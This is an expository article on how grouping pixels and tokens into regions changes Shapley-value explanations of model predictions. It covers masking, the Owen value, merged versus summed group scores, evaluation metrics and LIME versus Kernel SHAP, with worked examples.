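# Grouping pixels and tokens to compute Shapley explanations

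## Why pixels and tokens are grouped

A Shapley explanation divides the output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. If an image classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "goldfish", each part of the photograph receives a share of the difference between 0.8 and the probability for a blank image. The parts of an image may be single pixels or larger regions, and the parts of a text may be tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) or whole passages. The rule for computing the shares comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized it in machine learning under the name SHAP.

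Calculating Shapley scores exactly requires running the model once for every combination of visible parts, and each added part doubles the number of combinations. Images and texts have far too many pixels and tokens for that, so explainers, the programs that compute the scores, group them. They group neighbouring pixels into square patches or superpixels, and tokens into words or passages. Superpixels are connected regions of similar pixels, drawn by a segmentation algorithm. Grouping makes the calculation possible, but it also changes the scores.

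### Players, coalitions and masking

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the terms using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees are the players, any set $S$ of them is a coalition, and the value function $v(S)$ gives the profit when only the employees in $S$ come to work. Shapley's rule uses the profits of all possible coalitions to assign credit to each employee. In a model explanation, the players are parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are visible.

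Most models cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so the explainer has to replace the parts it removes. This step is called masking, and the replacement values are called the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues the options across 26 explanation methods, including zeros, a default grey, a blur, averages over values from a dataset, and plausible content from a generative model. In text, the explainer can delete the hidden tokens or replace them with a neutral mask token.

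A neutral replacement for masked pixels is hard to find. Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. A fixed colour gives no credit to pixels that already have that colour, since masking leaves them unchanged, and Chen and colleagues point out that an average-colour baseline therefore understates the importance of regions that resemble the average. Filling in a block may also add a feature that was not in the image. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, a 2024 paper, raises this problem for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it recommends blocking the network's attention to the hidden patches, which requires no fill colour.

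*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a two-number example of how much the scores depend on the baseline. The model multiplies its inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, so the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 if either number is masked, and each number scores 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), masking the first number changes nothing, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both pairs of scores are correct for their baselines.

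Drawing the replacements from data avoids a single arbitrary colour, but the explainer must then choose whether the drawn values have to fit the visible parts. If they do, correlated features share credit even where the model ignores some of them. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that does not use body mass index, yet the index still scores as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Draws that disregard the visible parts give credit only to features the model uses, but they produce unrealistic inputs.

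### The formula and its axioms

For a set $N$ of $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, or how much the output changes when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are present when $i$ arrives, if the players arrive one at a time in random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, the members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ ways and the remaining players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders.

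This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the whole amount, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry requires two players that make the same difference to every coalition to get the same score. The dummy axiom requires a player that never makes a difference to get zero. Additivity requires that if we add the value functions of two games with the same players, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two games.

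Sarpong and Commey sketch a short argument that no other rule satisfies all four. Set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero and consider a game whose value is 1 if all members of some team $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. Players in $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Every other game is a weighted sum of these team games, so additivity fixes its scores.

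Chen and colleagues stress that these guarantees concern the game $v$, not the model behind it. An explainer that regroups the pixels defines a new game, where the axioms still hold but apply to the new groups as players.

### A game with three players

Suppose a picture of a goldfish has three regions of equal size: the head, the tail and the water. The classifier gives these probabilities for "goldfish" when only the listed regions are visible.

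| Visible regions | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| head | 0.2 |
| tail | 0.1 |
| water | 0 |
| head, tail | 0.5 |
| head, water | 0.2 |
| tail, water | 0.1 |
| head, tail, water | 0.8 |

Three regions can be revealed in six orders. Each row below shows one order, starting from the fully masked picture, and lists the rise in probability as each region is revealed.

| Order of arrival | Head | Tail | Water |
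|---|---|---|---|
| head, tail, water | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| head, water, tail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| tail, head, water | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| tail, water, head | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| water, head, tail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| water, tail, head | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 0.8. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For the head, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for the tail alone and the water alone, and 1/3 for the two together, so its score is 0.2/3 + 0.4/6 + 0.2/6 + 0.7/3 = 0.4. The water's score of 0.1 comes entirely from the two orders in which it is added last, because it adds 0.3 when the head and tail are both present and nothing otherwise.

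### The cost of an exact answer

Three players needed eight runs of the model because each region is either visible or hidden, and $2^3 = 8$. In general, $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for 10 players and 1,048,576 for 20. Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation infeasible beyond roughly 20 players. At a thousand runs a second, 20 players would take about 17 minutes, 30 players 12 days and 40 players 35 years. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and its number of coalitions has 15,105 digits. A text of 300 tokens has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ coalitions. Faster hardware will not help much, since doubling the speed allows only one more player in the same time.

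Sampling reduces the number of runs while keeping the same players. An explainer can draw random orders and average the marginal contributions, or it can use Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, which fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of coalitions. Both procedures estimate the scores in the formula above, with random error that shrinks as the sample grows. Grouping instead changes the players. Merging the head and the tail into one player, the fish, leaves only four coalitions, with $v(\text{fish}) = 0.5$, $v(\text{water}) = 0$ and $v(\text{fish, water}) = 0.8$. The fish scores 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8, although the separate scores for the head and tail added up to 0.7. More sampling would not close that gap, because 0.65 is the fish's exact score when its head and tail can only be present or absent together.

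Even with sampling, computing Shapley values for single pixels takes too many model runs. For an image of 50,176 pixels, one random order takes 50,177 runs and gives only one marginal contribution per pixel, but a useful average needs many. The budget, the number of model runs allowed for one explanation, is usually much smaller. Chen and colleagues tested the main sampling estimators on tables with 10, 79 and 280 features. The image has nearly 180 times as many pixels as the largest table has features.

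Grouping also has benefits besides reducing computation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn that switching pixels on and off independently can have adversarial effects, in which slight changes to pixel values greatly change the model's confidence. To avoid this, their method, *RISE*, scores pixels using random masks that are drawn small and coarse, then smoothly enlarged to the size of the image. A score for a single pixel may also be of little use to a reader, such as a doctor who wants to know which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

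### Merging, splitting and refining

"Grouping" covers three different operations. One is merging, which turns each group into a single player with one score and does not score the pixels or tokens within it separately. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) uses a typical set-up, in which the segmentation algorithm SLIC divides an ImageNet photograph into 14 superpixels and grey replaces the absent ones. The value $v(S)$ is the probability that the network assigns, when only the superpixels in $S$ are present, to the class it predicts for the full picture. With 14 superpixels there are 16,384 coalitions, few enough to evaluate every one.

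Splitting keeps a score for every member and uses the groups to limit which coalitions count. In the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, the members of one group join one by one, while other groups join only as a whole. Refining starts with a few large groups and divides them further, following a hierarchy of nested groups that runs from the whole input down to its smallest units. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, cut an image into quarters, score the quarters in a four-player game that takes 16 model runs, and keep cutting only where the score is high enough.

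In a heatmap, a merged superpixel's colour shows the score of the whole region, while a map of split scores colours each pixel by its own share. The two kinds of heatmap look much the same, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how the importance adds up.

### How researchers measure explanations

No dataset records how important each pixel is to a trained network, so researchers compare explanations using indirect tests. They most want to know how faithful an explanation is, meaning how well its scores describe what the model uses rather than what looks sensible to a person.

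Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests, deletion and insertion. In deletion, the tester removes pixels from the image in order of decreasing score and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell steeply. In insertion, the tester adds the highest-scoring pixels first, and a large area is good. On the goldfish, with straight lines between the points, the ranking head, tail, water gives an insertion area of about 0.37 and a deletion area of about 0.17, and reversing the ranking swaps the two numbers.

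Both tests need masking, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different fill for each. They insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might mistake an oval piece on a plain canvas for a balloon. They replace deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, and subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get a single score. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of a very large image, so one version of the deletion curve plots the fraction removed on a logarithmic axis.

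Other tests compare the heatmap with an object that a person has outlined. The usual measure is intersection over union. The tester keeps the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold, counts those that lie inside the outline, and divides by the number of pixels that lie in either area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|},$$

where $A$ is the highlighted area and $G$ the outlined object. If 60 pixels light up, the object has 40 and they share 30, the result is 30/70, or 0.43. The threshold is up to the tester; *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) repeats the calculation at 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

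Overlap measures how closely an explanation matches the object in the image, while deletion measures how much the model's score falls when the highlighted regions are removed. The two can disagree, as in an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. An explanation that marks the road would describe the model correctly but score badly on overlap. The measures also disagreed in *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images. The heatmap method with the greatest average overlap with the lesions (0.269) highlighted regions whose deletion, on average, raised the model's score for the target class.

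The remaining measure is agreement between repeated runs. An explainer that samples coalitions gives somewhat different scores each time, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this variation from disagreement between methods. Some researchers compare how the runs rank features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs, where 1 means that every run gives the same order. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and reports 0.889 for LIME, an explainer that fits a linear model to randomly masked copies of the input. Others compare which features the runs select. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) computes the Jaccard coefficient, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in any run, and finds 0.74 for 20 runs of Kernel SHAP on one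 input with a budget of 200.

The two superpixel studies measure consistency by keeping the segments fixed and varying only the random samples. An explainer that evaluates all 16,384 coalitions of 14 superpixels is perfectly consistent by this measure, even if its scores would be very different with another set of 14.

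## What score a group receives: game theory from 1977 to 2025

Game theorists studied how grouping affects Shapley values decades before anyone applied them to images. Their groups were cartels, trading blocs and political parties, whose members agree in advance to bargain as a unit. The group receives a total, which its members then divide.

There are two natural ways to compute a group's score. The merged group score is the group's Shapley value when it enters the game as a single player. The summed group score is the sum of its members' Shapley values when they play separately. In the goldfish picture, the fish's merged score was 0.65, and its summed score, from the head and tail, was 0.7.

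### Owen's value for players in groups

Guillermo Owen published the best-known rule for dividing a group's total in 1977. Suppose the players fall into $m$ groups, and player $i$'s group has $b$ members. Let $p(s, n) = s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$ be the weight that Shapley's formula gives a coalition of $s$ players in a game with $n$. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give a formula that amounts to

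$$Ow_i = \sum_{R} \sum_{S} p(|R|, m)\; p(|S|, b)\,\bigl[v(\hat R \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(\hat R \cup S)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ runs over all sets of other groups, $\hat R$ contains all the members of the groups in $R$, and $S$ runs over all sets of $i$'s partners from its own group. Both $R$ and $S$ may be empty. The bracket is a marginal contribution, as in Shapley's formula, but the sum covers only coalitions that include every other group as a whole or not at all. The two weights are Shapley's, one for the game among groups and one for the game inside $i$'s group. If every player is its own group, or if all players form one group, the formula reduces to Shapley's.

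The same value is an average over orders of arrival. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, keeps only the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. If the head and tail of the goldfish form a group, the water cannot arrive between them, which leaves four of the six orders.

| Order of arrival | Head | Tail | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, tail, water | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
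| tail, head, water | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| water, head, tail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| water, tail, head | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (Owen value) | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.15 |

The head and the tail now add up to 0.65, the fish's merged score. He and colleagues cite a general result, which Winter verified in 1992, that the Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's merged score. A heatmap of Owen values therefore looks as detailed as a heatmap of Shapley values, but the values within each region add up to the score that region would have had as a single player.

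*The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes Owen's procedure as applying Shapley's rule twice. The groups first play against each other, which gives the fish 0.65. The members then play a second game to divide that amount, in which a subset of the group is worth what it would receive in the game among groups if the group's other members were absent. The head would get 0.2 against the water without the tail, and the tail would get 0.1 without the head. So the head adds 0.2 if it arrives first and 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 if it arrives second. Its score is the average, 0.375.

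Owen derived the value from five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom come from Shapley, and the other two replace Shapley's symmetry axiom. Two members of the same group get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition, and two groups get the same total if they make the same difference to every coalition of groups.

Some recent papers misprint Shapley's weights, so they are worth checking. Many authors write the weight as $1 / \bigl(n \binom{n-1}{|S|}\bigr)$, which equals the fraction with factorials. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) restates the symmetry and dummy axioms for groups of pixels, but its formulas for both the Shapley and the Owen value put the binomial coefficient in the numerator. With two players the error has no effect, because the coefficients are 1. With the three goldfish regions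 as separate players, it raises the weight of each one-member coalition from 1/6 to 2/3, and the three scores add up to 1.3 instead of 0.8. The weights of one player's marginal contributions must add up to 1, so a reader can catch the error by summing them.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct weights and works through a game with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Shapley's formula for player 1 has 32 marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other five players. Owen's has eight, because player 2 may be present or absent, and so may each of the other two groups as a whole. The four contributions in which exactly one of the other groups is present have weight 1/12, and the remaining four have weight 1/6.

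### Groups within groups

Owen's formula covers one level of grouping, but a hierarchy has several. Rashid and colleagues note that Owen had already sketched this case in his paper. Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989) gave the full theory, defining a value for a sequence of nested groupings. The Shapley and Owen values are special cases of it.

The rule about joining as a whole now applies at every level. Rashid and colleagues give an example with eight players. One half of the hierarchy contains the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the other half contains {5, 6}, {7} and {8}. For player 1, player 2 can join alone, players 3 and 4 can join only together, and players 5 to 8 can join only as a block of four, even though that block has subgroups. Player 1 therefore has eight marginal contributions with weight 1/8 each, compared with 128 in Shapley's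 formula. The members of every group at every level must arrive one after another, and only 192 of the 40,320 orders of eight players satisfy this. SHAP's Partition explainer computes the same value recursively on a binary tree.

### A model that needs three features

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If the features are revealed one at a time, the last one adds 1 and the other two add nothing. Each feature is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

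Now group $a$ with $b$. In the game between {$a$, $b$} and $c$, either player may arrive last, so each gets 1/2. To divide the group's half, take the Owen formula for $a$. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, write it out for this grouping:

$$Ow_a = \tfrac14\bigl[v(a) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac14\bigl[v(ab) - v(b)\bigr] + \tfrac14\bigl[v(ac) - v(c)\bigr] + \tfrac14\bigl[v(abc) - v(bc)\bigr].$$

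Only the last bracket is 1, and the others are 0. So $a$ gets 1/4, and by the same calculation so does $b$.

| Grouping | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all separate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {$a$, $b$} and $c$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $a$ and {$b$, $c$} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The model and its output for every combination of visible features are the same in all three rows, but $c$ looks twice as important as $a$ in the second row and half as important in the third. This difference comes from the axioms. Shapley's symmetry axiom gives $a$ and $c$ equal scores because they make the same difference to every coalition. Owen's axiom for groups gives {$a$, $b$} and {$c$} equal totals because the two groups make the same difference to each other. No division of the 1 can satisfy both requirements.

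Nesting makes the effect larger. Suppose a model needs all four features $a$, $b$, $c$, and $d$, and the hierarchy first separates $d$ from the rest, then $c$ from {$a$, $b$}, and finally $a$ from $b$. The scores are 1/2 for $d$, 1/4 for $c$, and 1/8 each for $a$ and $b$, although all four Shapley values are 1/4. In a binary hierarchy, if the model needs every feature, a feature's score halves with each split above it.

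Economists call the loss to $a$ and $b$ the Harsanyi paradox, in which players do worse by joining forces when every player is indispensable. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga discuss one remedy, which is to weight each group by its number of members, as a 1989 rule by Levy and McLean allows. The group {$a$, $b$} then has weight 2 against $c$'s 1, and the scores return to 1/3 each. This works less well for images, because a group's size can include pixels that don't matter. If the group also contains a pixel the model ignores, its weight rises to 3 and its total to 3/4, although its members' Shapley values still add up to 2/3.

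### When merged and summed scores differ

The three-feature model is one of the team games that Section 1 used to show that Shapley's rule is unique. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, and the weight of the game for a team $T$ is

$$\lambda_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

Economists call $\lambda_T$ the Harsanyi dividend of $T$. It is the interaction among the members of $T$, the part of the output that appears only when all of them are visible. In the goldfish picture, the dividend is 0.2 for the head alone, 0.1 for the tail alone, 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the pair, and 0.3 for all three regions together. These four add up to 0.8, and all other dividends are zero.

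Both values are easy to state in these terms. Shapley's rule divides each interaction equally among the members of $T$. Owen's rule divides it equally among the groups that $T$ touches, and then equally among the members of $T$ inside each group. If $m_T$ is the number of groups that $T$ touches and $B(i)$ is the group of player $i$, then, as He and colleagues write them,

$$\text{Shapley}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Owen}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{m_T\,|T \cap B(i)|}.$$

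Adding up the members of a group $B$ gives its two scores. From an interaction $T$ that touches $B$, the merged score receives the fraction $1/m_T$ and the summed score receives $|T \cap B|/|T|$. The difference is

$$\text{merged}(B) - \text{summed}(B) = \sum_{T \cap B \neq \emptyset} \lambda_T \left( \frac{1}{m_T} - \frac{|T \cap B|}{|T|} \right).$$

A term is zero when $B$ holds its proportional share of $T$, which is $|T|/m_T$ members. The table shows how the two methods divide an interaction of size 1 that spans several groups.

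| Members of the interaction in each group | Merged scores | Summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 |

An interaction inside one group also causes no difference, because that group gets all of it either way. So the scores can differ only if three or more features interact across groups and the groups contain unequal numbers of them. Even then, several such interactions may cancel out. For the fish, the only such interaction is the 0.3 among head, tail and water. It causes a difference of 0.3 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −0.05, which is the whole gap between 0.65 and 0.7.

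If a model has no interactions beyond pairs, every feature's Owen value equals its Shapley value, because two interacting features split the interaction's effect equally whether or not they share a group. Grouping such a model's features therefore reduces the number of model runs without changing any score. But an image classifier's interactions can involve more than two pixels, and superpixels differ in size, so unbalanced interactions should be common.

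Grouping can also raise a group's score, since interactions can be negative. Suppose the model outputs 1 when at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are visible, and 0 otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Each pair has an interaction of 1, and these sum to 3, so the three-way interaction must be −2 to bring the total down to the output of 1. If $a$ and $b$ are merged, the group produces an output of 1 on its own, while $c$ produces 0 alone and adds nothing to the group, so their scores are 1 and 0. A heatmap of these scores would show $c$ as irrelevant, even though the model uses all three in the same way.

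### The case for summed scores

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that this dependence on grouping makes merged scores unfair. They score training data rather than parts of an input. The players are training examples, $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the examples in $S$, and the groups are datasets from different owners, who might be paid according to their scores.

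Lee and colleagues set out five axioms. Two are the usual efficiency and linearity. The third gives a group zero if no subset of its members ever makes a difference. The fourth gives two groups of equal size equal scores if their members can be paired so that matching subsets always make the same difference. The fifth, which is new, requires that a group's score not depend on how the players outside it are grouped. They call this axiom faithfulness, a different use of the word from an explanation's faithfulness to a model.

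They prove that only the summed group score satisfies all five axioms. If every player is a group alone, the axioms reduce to Shapley's, so each player gets its Shapley value. If some players are then merged into a group, the players left single keep their scores by the new axiom. By efficiency, the group must get what remains, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. The new axiom also implies that regrouping the other players cannot change that amount. The argument does not depend on the data, so it holds for any value function and any grouping, including superpixels and passages of text.

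Lee and colleagues also describe an attack on merged scores. The owner of a dataset can collect a larger total for the same data by splitting it among several shell companies that enter the game as separate players. For example, suppose a model trained on $s$ examples has performance $1 - 2^{-s}$, and two owners have two examples each. Each owner gets a merged score of 0.469. If one owner registers its two examples as separate datasets, its total rises to 0.5 and the other owner's score falls to 0.4375.

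Their proof that splitting raises the expected total makes two assumptions about the data. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, so that expected performance depends only on how many there are. The third difference of expected performance must also be positive, which means that $g_s + g_{s+2}$ must exceed $2g_{s+1}$, where $g_s$ is the expected gain from adding one example to $s$ others. This fits a typical learning curve, on which the gain from each extra example shrinks, but by less each time. The result does not carry over to pixels, because they are not interchangeable draws.

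In a single fixed game, splitting a group may raise or lower its total. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) reports a 2003 result by Segal that needs no assumption about data. Merging two players never raises their total if no third player's presence reduces how much the two complement each other, and never lowers their total if no third player's presence increases how much they do. In the model that needs all three features, $a$ and $b$ complement each other only when $c$ is present, and merging them lowers their total from 2/3 to 1/2. In the model that needs any two, $a$ and $b$ complement each other only when $c$ is absent, and merging them raises their total from 2/3 to 1.

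Two experiments by Lee and colleagues show how large the effect can be. In the first, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the logos of four brands, with 30 images for each, then split the Google and Sprite images into sets of 20 and 10. With merged scores, Google and Sprite both received larger shares than Vodafone for generated images of the Vodafone logo, while summed scores stayed stable. In the second, they grouped 442 people in a diabetes dataset by sex, age, body mass index and every combination of the three, for a total of seven groupings. With merged scores, each of the three age bands (young, middle and old) was the most valuable under at least one grouping, whereas the young always ranked first with summed scores.

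The instability that false-name attacks exploit also occurs in image explanation, although no one there is using false names to earn a higher score. A segmentation algorithm with slightly different settings may cut the background into ten superpixels instead of five, which can change the object's merged score even though the object and the model are the same.

Lee and colleagues found a way to estimate a group's summed score directly, without first estimating a Shapley value for every member. In any game, a coalition's weight in the summed score depends only on its size and on how many of the group's members it contains. Their fast algorithm uses this fact and also assumes that $v$ is bounded and that the joint effect of swapping two examples shrinks quickly as the coalition grows. Under these assumptions, for a group that makes up a fixed fraction of $n$ players, the number of evaluations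 grows only slightly faster than $n$, whereas summing separate estimates takes on the order of $n^2$. In artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 players, the algorithm had the lowest average error of eight methods after 20,000 evaluations.

Class probabilities are bounded, but the other assumption is doubtful for images because one small region may decide the class however many other pixels are visible. A single training example among a million, by contrast, hardly matters. The theorem therefore identifies which score is stable under regrouping but gives no efficient way to compute it for images.

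### The case for merged scores

*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) traces the merged score to a 1989 generalization of the Shapley value by Gul. The merged score is the only one that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency when groups take the place of players. This does not contradict the theorem of Lee and colleagues, because the axioms differ. In the model that needs any two of three features, the dummy axiom for groups requires a score of zero for $c$ once $a$ and $b$ have merged. Lee and colleagues' version does not, because $c$ makes a difference when only $a$ or only $b$ is present.

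Flores and colleagues address a different problem, which is how to choose the best group of a given size, such as the people who should receive a message first so that it spreads through a network. Their Shapley group value treats the chosen group as one player and leaves everyone else single. In their example network of nine people, two centres have three contacts each, and a go-between links the centres. A coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and they are connected without going through anyone outside it, and 0 otherwise. The centres have the highest Shapley values, 0.386 each, followed by the go-between with 0.361, so the two centres are the best pair by summed scores. But their Shapley group value is 0.5, because they cannot reach each other without the go-between. A centre and the go-between together have a group value of 0.668.

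From such cases, Flores and colleagues conclude that a group score must be the merged one to account for synergy among members. They prove that when a player joins a group, the group's merged score rises by the player's Shapley value in the game without the group, plus the average degree to which the player and the group complement each other. The summed score rises by the same amount whichever group the player joins. However, summed scores also reflect synergy, because they give a group the full value of every interaction among only its own members, as merged scores do. The two methods differ only in how they score interactions that also involve outsiders.

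Flores and colleagues also identify the single assumption behind the disagreement. Their value is the only one that satisfies four axioms, one of which sets a group's share in a game where all $n$ players are indispensable. Under this axiom, a group of $c$ players acts as one representative among $n - c + 1$ and gets $1/(n-c+1)$. Changing this share to $c/n$ and keeping the other three axioms gives the summed score. The choice therefore depends on whether a group of indispensable players should count as one player or as several.

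The Shapley group value merges only the group being scored and treats each feature outside it as a separate player, whereas a typical superpixel explanation treats every group as a single player at once. Regrouping the outside features therefore cannot change a group's Shapley group value, but the values of different groups need not add up to the output. Suppose the model needs four features together, and they are split into two pairs. Each pair has a Shapley group value of 1/3, which leaves a third of the output unassigned. When both pairs are treated as single players at once, each gets 1/2.

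Another argument for the merged score, from Chen, Chen and Ye, is that it does not depend on how someone encodes the information inside a group. In their example, a credit model uses an applicant's income, the number of payments less than three months late, and the number more than three months late. An equivalent model could use the total number of overdue payments in place of the number less than three months late. The applicant has an income value of 20, no payments less than three months late, and 40 more than three months late. Either the income or the late payments alone would raise the output from a baseline near 0 to close to 1.

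In the original encoding, the count of shorter delays equals its baseline of zero, so it gets no credit. The longer delays and the income get 1/2 each, so the summed score for late payments is 1/2. In the alternative encoding, the total is also 40, and any one of the three features can bring the output close to 1. Each gets 1/3, so the summed score for late payments rises to 2/3. The merged score is 1/2 in both encodings.

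The same objection applies to text. Suppose a model needs two words to reach its answer. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, leaves one word whole and cuts the other into three pieces, all of them necessary. The summed scores are 1/4 for the whole word and 3/4 for the divided one. If each word is a single player, both get 1/2. Summed scores are stable when someone regroups the tokens, but they depend on how finely the tokenizer cuts the words.

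## Fixed superpixels and patches as players, from 2016

The simplest way to group pixels is to cut the image into regions once and treat each region as a player. The explainer runs a segmentation algorithm on the image, makes many copies, masks a random set of regions in each, and runs the model on every copy. It calculates one score per region from the outputs, either by averaging marginal contributions or by fitting a linear model whose inputs are 1 for a visible region and 0 for a masked one. Finally, it assigns each pixel its region's score.

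### LIME and Kernel SHAP on the same segments

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced this procedure under the name LIME. Their explainer greys out the hidden superpixels and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It fits the linear model to a limited number of selected superpixels, ten in their image example. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes. They also noted that the method cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the evidence is the tint of the whole picture and no set of superpixels accounts for it.

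*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes some details in which the LIME software differs from the LIME paper. By default, the software makes 1,000 copies of the image and masks each superpixel in each copy with probability 1/2. It fits the linear model to all the superpixels and usually highlights the five with the highest positive scores. The photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's main experiment had about 60 superpixels on average, which form roughly $10^{18}$ coalitions, so the 1,000 copies are a tiny sample.

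The default fill is the mean colour of the hidden superpixel. Segmentation algorithms look for regions of even colour, so this fill often changes very little, and a goldfish's smooth orange flank can score close to zero even if the classifier depends on it. A fixed colour can also fail. *LCE* (2024), a method for ultrasound images, reports a classifier that diagnosed an entirely black image as a benign tumour with a probability of 96%. With black as the fill, the Shapley values for the parts of a scan classified as benign can therefore add up to at most 0.04.

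Kernel SHAP can use the same segments, the same fill and the same kind of linear model as LIME. The difference lies in how much each masked copy counts in the fit. With $d$ superpixels, of which $k$ are visible, the default weights are

$$w_{\text{LIME}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{k/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{SHAP}} = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

where $\nu$ is a width that LIME sets to 0.25. LIME's weight falls steadily as more of the image disappears. Kernel SHAP's weight is the same for $k$ visible superpixels as for $k$ hidden ones, and it is infinite for the full image and for the fully masked one. For the three regions of the goldfish picture, the weights are as follows.

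| Visible regions | Weight in LIME | Weight in Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | infinite |

An infinite weight means the linear model must match that output exactly. Kernel SHAP's model therefore gives 0 for the masked picture and 0.8 for the full one, and its scores are the Shapley values: 0.4 for the head, 0.3 for the tail and 0.1 for the water. Applying LIME's weights to the same eight outputs gives scores of 0.52, 0.42 and 0.17. These add up to about 1.1, more than the 0.8 probability they are supposed to explain, and the fitted model predicts 0.71 for the full picture. Lundberg and Lee chose their weights to prevent this, and showed that LIME's weights, which are a rule of thumb, do not recover Shapley values.

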